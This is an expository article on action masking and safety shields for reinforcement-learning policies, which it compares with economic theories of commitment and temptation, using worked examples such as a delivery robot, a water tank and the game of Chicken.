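# Action masking and shielding as commitment devices for learned policies

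## Planner, policy and permitted actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. It learns a policy, which is a rule that maps the current state of a task to an action or to probabilities of actions. Engineers often add a second component, with a model of the task, that removes some actions before the policy chooses or blocks them afterwards. Action masking and shielding are two common ways of doing this. They work much like what economists call commitment devices, which are arrangements people make in advance to put a temptation out of their own reach.

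### A robot at a junction

The usual formal description of such a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward for each such transition. "Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that matters for what comes next. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines the return as R = Σ γᵗ rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Since chance affects what happens, the goal is to maximise the expected return, which is the average over many runs.

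In one example, a delivery robot stands at a junction with a parcel for the loading dock. The left corridor is short but passes an open stairwell. If the robot goes left, it has an 80% chance of reaching the dock on its first step, for a reward of 10, and a 20% chance of falling down the stairs, for a reward of −30. The corridor straight ahead is long but safe, and the robot reaches the dock on its third step, also for a reward of 10. If the robot goes right, to a charging station, it gives up the delivery and receives a reward of 3. The discount factor is 0.9.

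The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Going left has the value 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, going straight 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, and going right 3. Suppose training stopped early, and the resulting policy goes left 50% of the time, straight 30% and right 20%. Its expected return at the junction, the state value V(s), is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 8.1 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.03. The advantage of an action is its action value minus the state value, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

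| Action | Probability under the policy | Action value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, past the stairwell | 0.5 | 2.0 | −2.03 |
| Straight on | 0.3 | 8.1 | +4.07 |
| Right, to the charger | 0.2 | 3.0 | −1.03 |

The example is simpler than most tasks because the robot makes only one real decision, so the action values do not depend on what the policy would do later. In a longer task they do, and an action can look poor just because the policy handles its consequences badly.

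A policy can come to prefer the worst of the three actions through luck alone. A robot that has tried the left corridor five times has about one chance in three of never having fallen (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). After five tries without a fall, the corridor appears to be worth 10, more than the safe route's true value of 8.1.

### Looking ahead and acting from habit

An agent can choose at the junction in two quite different ways. A model-based planner has the transition probabilities and rewards, or estimates of them, and works out the consequences of each action before choosing, computing something like the table above. A model-free policy has only stored values or preferences, learned from past rewards, and acts on them without looking ahead. It is also called a reactive policy because it only reacts to the current state.

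The planner and the reactive policy respond differently when the world changes. If someone locks a door in the long corridor and the planner's model includes this fact, the next plan takes another route. The reactive policy can't represent the fact, because its stored value for going straight is a single number with no record of which door or reward it came from. The robot has to run into the locked door, perhaps many times, before that value falls. Psychologists make nearly the same distinction between goal-directed and habitual behaviour. Rats with only moderate training at pressing a lever for food press much less once experimenters have made the food unpleasant, but rats with long training carry on pressing. Similarly, people who have moved house sometimes drive to their old address out of habit.

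Looking ahead is slow, so none of this makes the planner the better component overall. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports experiments with a two-player version of the game Snake, in which a snake picks a corridor at each crossing while a program calculates the risk of collision in every available corridor. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, but at 20 steps the worst case was about three seconds. The time grew exponentially with the number of steps, and close to 30 steps the average passed ten seconds and the worst cases took minutes. A trained policy needs only one table lookup, or one pass through a neural network, however far off the consequences are.

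Planning also needs a model, and it is often possible to model the dangerous part of a task even when a faithful model of the whole is hard to get. In Alshiekh and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, designers can specify in advance that the car must keep to its lane, stop at red lights and obey the speed limit, while a learning algorithm picks up how a particular passenger weighs speed against smoothness. Their example of a car heading for a cliff shows why enforcing such rules still requires looking ahead. A rule that reacts at the edge comes too late, so the supervising program must rule out every state from which the car can no longer stop, which may mean braking far from the edge.

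The planner, which may be a program or a human supervisor, uses its model to decide which actions are acceptable, and the policy picks among them using what it has learned about reward. The planner only has to exclude some bad actions, which is easier than finding the best one, though a planner with a poor model can exclude the wrong actions.

### Masks, shields and car keys

The permitted set consists of the actions left to the policy in a given state. An action mask labels each action as permitted or excluded, sets the probability of the excluded ones to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to one. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example in which a policy assigns each of four actions a probability of 0.25, and masking one raises each of the others to about 0.33. Masks are common in games, where they mostly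 exclude moves that the rules make impossible in the current state. The same paper cites Berner and colleagues (2019) for a figure of 1,837,080 actions in the video game Dota 2, where buying an item, for example, is invalid whenever the player lacks the gold.

A shield is a component that a designer computes from a model and a safety requirement. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two positions for it. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-shield checks the chosen action and, only if it is unsafe, replaces it with another, called the fallback action.

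The safety filter used in control engineering is closely related to the post-shield and usually works on continuous commands, such as steering angles or motor torques. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes it as a monitor that evaluates each proposed command and a mechanism that replaces unsafe ones. According to the survey, the filter depends on up-to-date state estimates, on meeting control deadlines and on having a feasible alternative command.

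A mask and a post-shield can give different expected returns even when they block the same action. Suppose the planner rules out the left corridor. A mask changes the policy's probabilities to 0.6 for straight on and 0.4 for right, which raises the expected return from 4.03 to 6.06. A post-shield replaces each attempt to go left with a fallback. The expected return is 4.53 if the fallback is the charging station and 7.08 if it is the long corridor.

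Restricting a policy's actions is like a guest handing over their car keys on arriving at a party. At midnight the guest can still take a taxi or sleep on the sofa, but driving is no longer a permitted action. The guest made this decision while their judgement was good, expecting it to be worse later. The drawback is that they can't drive even if they have drunk nothing and somebody needs a lift to hospital.

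### Why fewer options should not help

All this runs against an elementary fact. If B is a subset of the available actions A, then the highest action value in B cannot exceed the highest in A:

max over a in B of Q(s, a) ≤ max over a in A of Q(s, a).

A perfect chooser, who knows the action values and always takes the highest, therefore never gains from losing an option. At the junction, this chooser earns 8.1 with or without the left corridor, but only 3 without the straight corridor. People nevertheless pay to shrink their own menus, and economists' theories of why they do so also partly explain why restricting options can help machines.

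There is good evidence that masks help learned policies. Huang and Ontañón trained programs to harvest resources in a simplified strategy game. With a mask that limited which units the program could select or target, the average return was 40 on maps of all four sizes. Without the mask, and with no penalty for invalid moves, the return was about 30 on the smallest map and never above 1 on the other three. Adding penalties did not solve the problem on the larger maps. On the largest, a random choice of which unit to command was valid about once in 300 tries, so the unmasked program rarely did anything that could earn a reward.

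The masked actions in this experiment were worthless, so the mask would have made no difference to an optimal policy. It helped only because the learner had to learn from a limited number of trials. The gain is sometimes smaller. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) tested three network designs on Craftax, a game of crafting and dungeon exploration with 43 actions. The mask raised the return from 26.9 to 30.4 for the simplest network and from 43.9 to 45.6 for the strongest. On an easier version of the game, the differences were under one point, and the mask slightly lowered one network's return.

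The inequality still holds, but it concerns the best action in a set, and a learned policy does not reliably take the best action. Its value estimates may be wrong, as the robot's are, or it may not yet have the experience needed to form any. Which of these problems occurs depends a good deal on when the mask is present.

### When the mask is present

A mask can be present while the policy learns, while it runs, or both. Masking can help in one of these arrangements but not in another, so results from one do not carry over to the others.

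A planner can add a mask to a policy that was trained without restriction. The policy stays the same, but some of its choices are blocked. The robot's rise from 4.03 to 6.06 came from masking of this kind, and it depended on the blocked action being worse than its replacement, which is not guaranteed. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) states that, for controllers in general, interference may reduce performance when the shield and controller pursue different objectives, and may improve it when their objectives are similar, especially in unusual situations.

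A policy trained under the same mask it will run under gathers its experience inside the permitted set and can adapt to it. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compares this arrangement, which it calls pre-shielding, with adding the shield after training, which it calls post-shielding. These terms refer to when the shield is added, not to whether it acts before or after the policy chooses an action. In a cruise control task, where a car has to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it, the average cost was 6,912 with the shield present from the start and 11,371 with the shield added after training. Choosing better replacement actions reduced the late-shielded cost only to 10,768 at best. The likely reason is that the unshielded learner had learned to rely on actions the shield would later forbid. Across the paper's tasks,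 agents with no shield and only a light penalty for violations had the lowest cost, but they broke the safety requirement.

The Snake experiments gave similar results. When both agents played with the shield on, the one trained with it won 96 of 100 games and the one trained without it won 54.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the filter as part of the environment. When the policy proposes action a in state s, the filter outputs φ(s, a), so the policy is in effect learning in a new decision process with transitions P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)). The paper considers a perfect filter, which intervenes only when the proposed action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe for ever. It proves that a policy that is optimal in this filtered process, and runs through the same filter, earns as much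 reward as the best safe policy.

The word "safe" matters in that sentence. Suppose the robot fell down the stairs only once in a hundred trips. Going left would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 30 = 9.6, better than the long corridor, but a filter that forbids any chance of a fall would still block it. The theorem guarantees only 8.1. A shield may also do little to help or harm performance. In one test task in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), the shield barely improved the agent's results because the agent could easily take another action that was just as good as the blocked one.

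A mask used in training has to be removed later when the simulator can report which actions are valid but the physical machine cannot. Zabounidis and colleagues tested the effect of removal by running three Craftax policies without the mask they were trained with. All three scored −0.9, including the strongest, which had scored 45.6 with the mask. The network trained without a mask still scored 43.9. The mask had separated valid from invalid actions at every step of training, so the masked networks had never had to learn the difference.

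In Huang and Ontañón's harvesting game the fall was smaller, from 40 to about 34 on the smallest map and about 17 on the largest. Even 17 was far better than any result from programs trained without a mask on that map, so training with a mask and then removing it worked better there than never using one. In Craftax, never using a mask worked better. One plausible reason for the difference is that the harvesting mask covered only the choice of units, so the program still had to learn which directions and other details made an order valid.

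## Why a smaller set of options can be worth more

A diner who picks a restaurant is also picking the menu from which they will later choose a dish. Economists use "menu" for any set of options from which someone will choose later. A planner that fixes the permitted set of a learned policy is in a similar position to the diner. Since the 1950s, economists have studied when a person should want a shorter menu, and much of their answer, though not all, applies to policies.

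### Menus and uncertain tastes

People who expect to order the best dish on offer should judge a menu by its best dish. If u(a) is the value of dish a, the value of menu A is

U(A) = max over a in A of u(a).

By this measure, adding a dish never makes a menu worse, just as a mask never helps a robot that always chooses the best action at the junction.

A menu can even be worth more than any single option on it. *Preference for Commitment* (Dean, 2017) gives the example of someone who decides today which drinks will be available on a day six months away, which is equally likely to be windy or sunny. Cocoa is worth 3 if the day is windy and 1 if it is sunny, while lemonade is worth 1 if it is windy and 2 if it is sunny. Cocoa alone is worth 2 on average and lemonade alone 1.5, but a menu with both is worth 2.5 because the person can choose after seeing the weather. The extra 0.5 over cocoa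 alone is option value.

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies preferences in which a menu is always at least as good as any smaller menu inside it, and two menus combined may be strictly better than either one. A person with these preferences behaves as if they had a list of possible future tastes and valued a menu by adding up the value of its best dish for each taste.

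Nobody with these preferences would ever pay to lose an option. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended the theory so that a person may also want commitment in some contingencies. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, give a version with finitely many terms:

V(A) = Σᵢ max over a in A of wᵢ(a) − Σⱼ max over a in A of vⱼ(a).

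Each wᵢ is a taste the person may have later, and each vⱼ is a temptation they would rather not feel. Adding a dish improves the menu if it raises the first sum and makes it worse if it raises the second. With no vⱼ terms, the formula reduces to Kreps's case.

### The later self who overrules the plan

The oldest account of why someone would want fewer options, Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), is about planning over time rather than menus. It begins with Odysseus ordering his sailors to bind him and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz imagined a person with a fixed stock of goods to consume over a period of time. At date τ, the person weights pleasure at date t by λ(t − τ), which depends only on how far away t is. The best plan spreads consumption so that the weighted value of consuming a little more is the same at every date.

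When τ moves forward, the person applies the same weights from a new starting point, so the relative importance of two future dates may change even though nothing unexpected has happened. Strotz proved that a person who keeps reconsidering will stick to the plan only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, so that each further unit of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion.

Having the option to wait can leave a person worse off. The economist George Akerlof described putting off posting a parcel for months. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, model this delay by multiplying any effort due today by a factor b greater than 1. Suppose that posting the parcel takes 10 units of effort, each day up to and including the day it is posted adds a loss of 2, and b is 1.5. Posting it today then feels like 15 + 2 = 17, while posting it tomorrow feels like 10 + 4 = 14. The sender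 waits, and the next day waiting again looks better by 3. If the deadline is day 30, the sender posts the parcel then, for a total of 10 + 60 = 70 instead of the 12 it would have been on day 1.

Strotz thought people who know this about themselves have two sensible responses. They can precommit by removing the later options or attaching a penalty to them, or they can choose the best plan they will actually follow, which he called consistent planning. His examples of precommitment include insurance policies, Christmas savings clubs with poor rates of return, and his own decision to spread a nine-month salary over twelve months although he could have used the interest. He thought the real puzzle was why people don't precommit more, and he attributed this to uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities, which also makes people pay for extra options. The cocoa problem therefore limits how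 far anyone should bind themselves.

It is also unclear whose interests the restriction serves. Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals," and he doubted that an outsider could say which of them should be in charge.

The return in reinforcement learning weights a reward t steps away by γᵗ, the only pattern of weights that Strotz found to prevent conflict between earlier and later preferences. A policy that maximises expected return therefore gains nothing from having its later actions restricted. If restricting a learned policy helps, the reason must be something other than a conflict between its preferences over time.

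### What it costs to resist

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, dropped the idea that preferences change over time. Their diner wants a vegetarian lunch in the morning and knows that at lunchtime a hamburger will be tempting. The diner has one stable ranking of menus, and the temptation is part of it:

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y).

Here u(x) is the value of dish x when it is the only one available, and v(x) measures how tempting it is. At lunchtime the diner orders whatever has the highest u + v. Self-control lowers the diner's utility by the difference in v between the most tempting dish on the menu and the dish ordered.

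Dean gives salad a u of 4 and a v of 0, fish 2 and 1, and burger 1 and 4. The formula then gives these values:

| Menu | Dish ordered | Cost of self-control | Value of menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | Salad | 0 | 4 |
| Salad, fish | Salad | 1 | 3 |
| Fish | Fish | 0 | 2 |
| Salad, burger | Burger | 0 | 1 |
| Salad, fish, burger | Burger | 0 | 1 |

The diner has two reasons to prefer the salad bar. If the menu included a burger, they would order it, because its u + v is 5 and the salad's is 4, and their lunch would be worth only 1. If it included fish instead, they would still order the salad, but resisting the fish would lower the value of the lunch by 1. Removing only the fish from the full menu doesn't help, because only the most tempting dish counts, and that is the burger.

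Gul and Pesendorfer showed that a person's choices among menus fit the formula if and only if they meet a few conditions. Most of these conditions are standard in the theory of choice under risk. The new one is set betweenness, which requires that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the two combined are no better than A and no worse than B. The salad and fish example satisfies it, since the menu with only salad is worth 4, the menu with both is worth 3, and the menu with only fish is worth 2. For a person who feels no temptation, the combined menu would be exactly as good as A.

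Gul and Pesendorfer also considered a person who finds temptation too hard to resist, a case they call overwhelming temptation. This person always picks the option with the highest v, though u still determines how good the result is. The menu of salad and fish is then worth only 2, because the diner orders the fish. This person behaves exactly like Strotz's, but the question of whose interests count does not arise, because there is only one set of preferences. Removing the burger makes the person better off, and there is no competing self to object.

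### The planner and the doer

Another family of models splits the person in two. In Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin's planner-doer model, a person is both a farsighted planner and a myopic doer (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2017). *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Thaler and Shefrin, 1977) describes the person as an organisation and compares self-control to the problem of an employer whose employee has other interests. It also adds the means of control that Strotz's model lacked. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine later built a similar dual-self model, with a short-run self that cares only about immediate rewards.

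Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, carried the idea over to Markov decision processes. System 1 is fast and automatic, system 2 is slow and deliberate, and each has its own reward function and its own discount factor. System 2 makes the decisions but pays a cost for departing from what system 1 would do:

value of a = r₂(a) − ψ × [r₁(a*) − r₁(a)],

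where a* is system 1's favourite action and ψ sets how expensive control is. In the example, a donut is worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, while a kale smoothie is worth 0 and 1. The agent chooses kale for immediate consumption only if ψ is at most 2. If it is choosing today what to eat tomorrow, and system 1 discounts by 0.6 a day and system 2 by 0.99, it chooses kale for any ψ up to 3.3. Between 2 and 3.3 the agent eats donuts today and would gladly sign up for kale tomorrow.

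Peysakhovich then put both foods on a grid, set ψ to 5 and calculated where the agent would walk. From the corner, the agent went around the donut to reach the kale, and in one version of the model it stayed well away from the donut. When it was next to the donut, it ate it. The detour works as a commitment device because distance makes the donut less attractive to system 1, even though nothing on the grid is locked.

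Peysakhovich suggests that system 1 may be a model-free learner. After a few donuts it has learned that they are delicious, but the harm from breaking the diet comes too late for it to connect the two. Such a learner is very close to a reactive policy. However, the grid experiment doesn't show how this kind of error would arise or fade with learning, because both systems had fixed rewards and planned perfectly.

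Peysakhovich also applied a standard method for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour to data from the two-system agents. The method assumes that agents are rational, so it wrongly inferred that these agents liked donuts, because those that started near one ate it. A planner designing a restriction could make the same mistake if it inferred a task's goals from the behaviour of an imperfect policy, and it would then protect the actions it should remove.

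### How far the comparison holds for a learned policy

For a learned policy, u is most naturally the true action value Q(s, a), and v is the value the policy has learned. Suppose the delivery robot has made five lucky trips past the stairwell and now values the left corridor at 10, although its true value is 2. It values the other two actions correctly, at 8.1 for straight on and 3 for the charger. If it always takes the action with the highest learned value, it goes left. With left masked, it goes straight on and earns 8.1.

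This is Gul and Pesendorfer's case of overwhelming temptation, in which v determines the choice and the planner's u measures its value. Their main formula would give a different result. Straight on has the highest u + v, at 16.2, so the robot would resist the left corridor. Resisting would reduce the value of the full menu by 10 − 8.1 = 1.9, to 6.2. But the robot has no second faculty that could resist, and the presence of an action it does not take does not lower the menu's value. Masking an action that a finished policy would never choose is therefore worth nothing, unlike taking fish off the menu, which was worth a point to a diner who was going to eat salad anyway.

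The robot's "temptation" is also a mistake, whereas a diner at lunchtime really does want the burger, and eating more burgers might not change that. The robot overrates the left corridor because five trips are too few to judge it, and a few falls would correct the estimate. A mask against this kind of error may be valuable early in training but useless or even harmful later.

Some policies do have something like a rival preference. Suppose the designers trained the robot with a discount factor of 0.5, perhaps to make learning easier, while the planner uses 0.9. The policy values the long corridor at 0.5² × 10 = 2.5, less than the 3 it gets at the charger, so it will keep choosing the charger however much experience it collects. If the planner masks the charger, the policy takes the long corridor, because 2.5 is still more than the 2 from going left. The planner values this outcome at 8.1,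 compared with 3 for the charger. The conflict is between two parties with different discount factors, each consistent over time, so Thaler and Shefrin's employer and employee seem a better comparison than Odysseus.

A policy that chooses at random fits the later work of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini better than it fits set betweenness. They give the example of a dieter who would most like a menu with only broccoli. Adding chocolate cake makes the menu worse, and so does adding potato chips, and adding both makes it worse still, since two snacks are harder to resist than one. Set betweenness rules this out, because the menu with everything on it combines the other two and should therefore be no worse than the worse of them. The robot with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 behaves just like the dieter:

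| Permitted actions | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Straight on | 8.1 |
| Straight on, charger | 6.06 |
| Straight on, left | 4.29 |
| All three | 4.03 |

Each bad action available to a learned policy takes some probability away from the good one, so the damage adds up, whereas in Gul and Pesendorfer's model only the most tempting option does harm. Dekel and colleagues also allow for people who are unsure which temptation they will face. Such people sometimes turn out to have committed too much or too little. Protection against one temptation can also make another harder to deal with. For example, a person who has locked away their savings may be less able to pay for house repairs. A planner that does not know where a policy errs has much the same difficulty.

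The economic theory gives no reason to trust the planner. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner chooses the restaurant, bears the consequences, and reveals u and v by choosing. A policy never chooses its own permitted set. The planner decides what counts as return and which actions threaten it, and if the planner's model is wrong, the policy's preferences won't reveal the error. The theory shows that a restriction can help a certain kind of agent, but whether it helps a particular policy depends on the action values.

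### Deleting edges from a task graph

Restrictions in real tasks usually affect a sequence of choices. Kleinberg and Oren represent a task as a graph in which nodes are stages of progress and edges are steps with costs, and the agent has to get from a start node to a goal. At each node, the agent counts the next step at full cost and multiplies the cost of every later step by a fraction β. It takes one step along the path with the lowest total, then recalculates. If there is a reward at the goal, the agent also multiplies that by β, and gives up when the lowest total exceeds the discounted reward.

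In their example, a student has three weeks to complete two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with two. The reward for passing is 16, and β is ½. After an idle first week, doing one project in each remaining week appears to take 4 + 4/2 = 6 units, while doing both in the last week appears to take 1 + 9/2 = 5.5, so the student puts off the work. In the last week, doing both projects takes 9 units and the reward appears to be worth only 8, so the student drops out. If the instructor requires one project by the end of week two, which amounts to deleting one node from the graph, the student does one project in each of the last two weeks and passes. The total effort is then 9 for a reward of 16, compared with 2 for no reward without the deadline.

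Such a restriction could not help an agent that weighs present and future effort equally. Kleinberg and Oren also found that a designer who wants the agent to follow a given path may have to keep some nodes that are not on it. The agent keeps going partly because it expects to take an easier route later, though it never does. This contradicts Gul and Pesendorfer's assumption that an option nobody chooses can only do harm.

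*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) studies agents that foresee their own bias and collect rewards along the way. Suppose such an agent can stop at any of five points for a reward of 1, 1.9, 3.61, 6.86 or 13.03, and counts an immediate reward double. At the fourth point it would stop, because 2 × 6.86 is more than 13.03. Knowing this, it would stop at the third point, and by the same reasoning at the second and the first, so it collects only 1. Without the option to stop at the fourth point, the agent can expect to reach the fifth, so it waits and collects 13.03.

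They also proved that in any graph with n nodes, where n is larger than the bias factor b, and for any k above 2, a designer can ensure that the agent collects at least n⁻ᵏ of the best possible reward by deleting at most a fraction 2/k of the edges. The proof sorts edges by the size of their rewards. The agent loses little if it leaves the best path for a very large reward, and a very small reward can draw it away only when the loss is small. The large losses come from the edges in between, and some band of sizes always contains few enough of them to delete.

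The guarantee is weak for small graphs. Deleting no more than a tenth of the edges requires k to be 20, which with 100 nodes guarantees only 10⁻⁴⁰ of the best reward. In the stopping problem above, extended to 100 nodes, the agent loses a factor of only about 10²⁷ with no deletions. The theorem becomes informative for much larger graphs, where exponentially growing losses exceed any fixed power of n. The proof also requires the designer to know the best path already, and such a designer could simply tell the agent to take it.

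Removing the most tempting option can also lead the agent to choose another bad one. In *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026) describe an engineer, Bob, whose team lead, Alice, wants him to run a full evaluation before he deploys a program. Bob halves every cost after the next step, so a shortcut with little testing appears to cost 16, a simplified route with partial tests 18, and the thorough route 20. He also halves the reward, from 36 to 18. If Alice removes the shortcut, Bob takes the simplified route and still skips the full evaluation. If she removed that route too, he would give up. She succeeds by removing the shortcut and adding a low-cost link from the simplified route to the thorough one, which Bob prefers to the rest of the simplified route when he reaches it. A mask can only remove options, so a planner limited to masking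 could not get Bob to run the full evaluation.

Choosing what to delete from the graph so that the agent reaches the goal is NP-complete, according to the survey of earlier work in *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (2024), which means that nobody knows a fast method that works for every graph. *Time-inconsistent Planning: Simple Motivation Is Hard to Find* (2019) proves that the problem remains NP-complete even if the reduced graph may have only one point at which the agent has a choice. Belova and colleagues found a method that is fast when the graph is nearly tree-shaped and its paths have few distinct weights. The problem is easy when agents foresee their own bias, and Kleinberg and colleagues solve it by working backwards from the goal. All these results assume that the designer has an exact model of the agent's errors, which a planner supervising a neural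 network does not have.

### Binding oneself to influence somebody else

The economist Thomas Schelling made famous a reason for giving up options that requires no weakness or error at all. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. In this version, the first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff:

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver drives on |
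|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **First driver drives on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing only their own. This game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other drives on. In the third, each driver drives on with probability 0.1, and each gets an average payoff of −0.1. If all three are equally likely, the first driver's expected payoff is about −0.03.

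Suppose the first driver visibly removes the steering wheel. The second driver's best reply is to swerve, and the first driver gets 1. The gain comes entirely from the other driver's response. If the second driver failed to notice one time in ten and drove on, the first driver would average 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, no better than in the third equilibrium. If both drivers removed their steering wheels, they would crash.

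Simulations of small random games give a rough idea of how often losing an option helps. Each simulation fills a table with random payoffs between 0 and 1, finds all the Nash equilibria, and averages each player's payoff over them. It then deletes one of the first player's options and repeats the calculation. The first player usually gains in fewer than a third of games, most often when both players have many options, and the second player gains in about half. By comparison, a perfect chooser with no opponent would never gain from losing an option. But real games do not have random payoffs, and players do not settle on each equilibrium equally often. The simulation also ignores that players binding themselves would choose carefully which option to give up.

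A robot alone in a corridor cannot gain anything in this way, because nothing around it reacts to which actions are masked. A self-driving car among other drivers might, but a safety shield would probably remove the wrong option. In Chicken, driving on is the action that can cause a crash, so the shield would leave the car able only to swerve. A second driver who knew this would drive on every time, and the shielded car would get −1, compared with an average of −0.03 when it had both options.

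## How shields and masks are computed and enforced

A planner must identify unsafe actions, including those that cause harm many steps later, before it can block them. The classical method treats the environment as an opponent that always does the worst thing the model allows.

### From a safety requirement to a permitted set

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second regardless of the valve's setting. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. A learner controls the valve and tries to save energy, without knowing in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

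The designer first writes the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Software then translates it into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that updates its state each second based on what happened. To check the valve rule, the automaton only needs to store the current setting and how recently it changed. Any breach of the requirement sends the automaton to an error state.

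A second automaton, called an abstraction, describes the tank by listing which water levels can follow which. It needs no probabilities and can leave out the heater, but it must include every change in water level that could happen in the real tank.

Combining the two automata gives a game with 602 states. In each round the environment chooses the next observation of the water level, and the controller chooses a valve setting. The controller loses if the requirement's automaton reaches its error state. If the tank does something the abstraction rules out, the controller wins automatically, so the shield offers no guarantee in that case. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) stress that a shield cannot prevent a danger that its model leaves out.

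The last step is to find the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can avoid errors forever, whatever the environment does. The algorithm first removes the error states. It then removes any state where every available action could lead to a removed state, and repeats this until a pass removes nothing.

A robot in a corridor of five cells is an example small enough to work through by hand. Cell 5 is an open stairwell. The robot can move forward or back, and moving back from cell 1 leaves it where it is. Cells 3 and 4 are wet, so if the robot tries to move back from either one, it may slide one cell forward instead.

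| Cell | Forward leads to | Back leads to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Safe, both actions permitted |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Safe, only back permitted |
| 3 (wet) | 4 | 2 or 4 | Removed in the second pass |
| 4 (wet) | 5 | 3 or 5 | Removed in the first pass |
| 5 (stairwell) | – | – | Unsafe from the start |

The first pass removes cell 4, because either action there could end in the stairwell. The second removes cell 3, because either action could lead to cell 4. The third pass removes nothing, since a robot in cell 2 can always get back to cell 1. If W is the winning region, the permitted set in state s is

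permitted(s) = {a : every state that can follow s under a is in W}.

The shield therefore blocks the step from cell 2 to cell 3, even though the robot would still be two cells from the stairs and might well get back.

In the water tank, the same procedure gives two limits. Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds in which up to 6 litres may flow in and none out. The level must stay below 100, so the shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93. Closing the valve commits the controller to three seconds in which 3 litres may flow out, so the shield allows this only when the level is at least 4.

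The elimination takes time proportional to the size of the game, but the game grows quickly when safety depends on more than the present position. For example, whether a car one metre from a wall is safe depends on its speed. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) studies limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), which require a memory of recent positions. On a grid of about 40 by 40 positions, the standard construction took 39.7 seconds on a laptop, while a method that discards unsafe speeds before it considers accelerations took 1.37 seconds. On a grid of about 540 by 120 with one further limit, only the second method finished within a minute. Neither did when the car was faster and the limits were looser.

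Designers can often keep the game small by leaving out whatever does not affect safety, such as a drone's destination. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

### Maximal permissiveness

A shield that only lets a car brake would be safe but useless. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives two properties a good shield should have. A shield is safe if every policy run through it meets the safety requirement. It is maximally permissive if it leaves unchanged every policy that already meets the requirement without a shield.

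The classical shield has both properties. Any action it blocks could take the system out of the winning region, to a state from which the environment can force an error, so no safe shield could permit it. Any action it permits leads to a state from which safety can still be guaranteed, however the system got there. Permitting one action never makes it necessary to forbid another later, so the shield can permit all such actions. It also needs no memory beyond the current state of the game.

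However, a shield is "maximally permissive" only relative to the model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that for each blocked action there is some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far in which the action could lead to a breach whatever the learner did next. The real environment may be safer than that. If the tank's outflow never exceeded half a litre per second, closing the valve at 3 litres would be harmless, but the shield would still block it.

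### Four ways to enforce the result

A planner that has the permitted set still needs a rule for what to do when the policy favours an action outside it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the methods into masking, replacement and projection.

Masking is the usual way to apply a pre-shield. Let φ(s, a) be 1 if action a is permitted in state s and 0 otherwise. The masked policy is

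π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ_b φ(s, b) π(b | s),

where the sum runs over all actions b. Dividing by the sum is called renormalisation, and it keeps the ratios between permitted actions as they were. Masking requires the planner to check all the actions before the policy chooses, and a learning algorithm that accepts a mask. The formula breaks down if the policy gives every permitted action a probability of zero. Heck and colleagues handle this case by choosing uniformly among the permitted actions.

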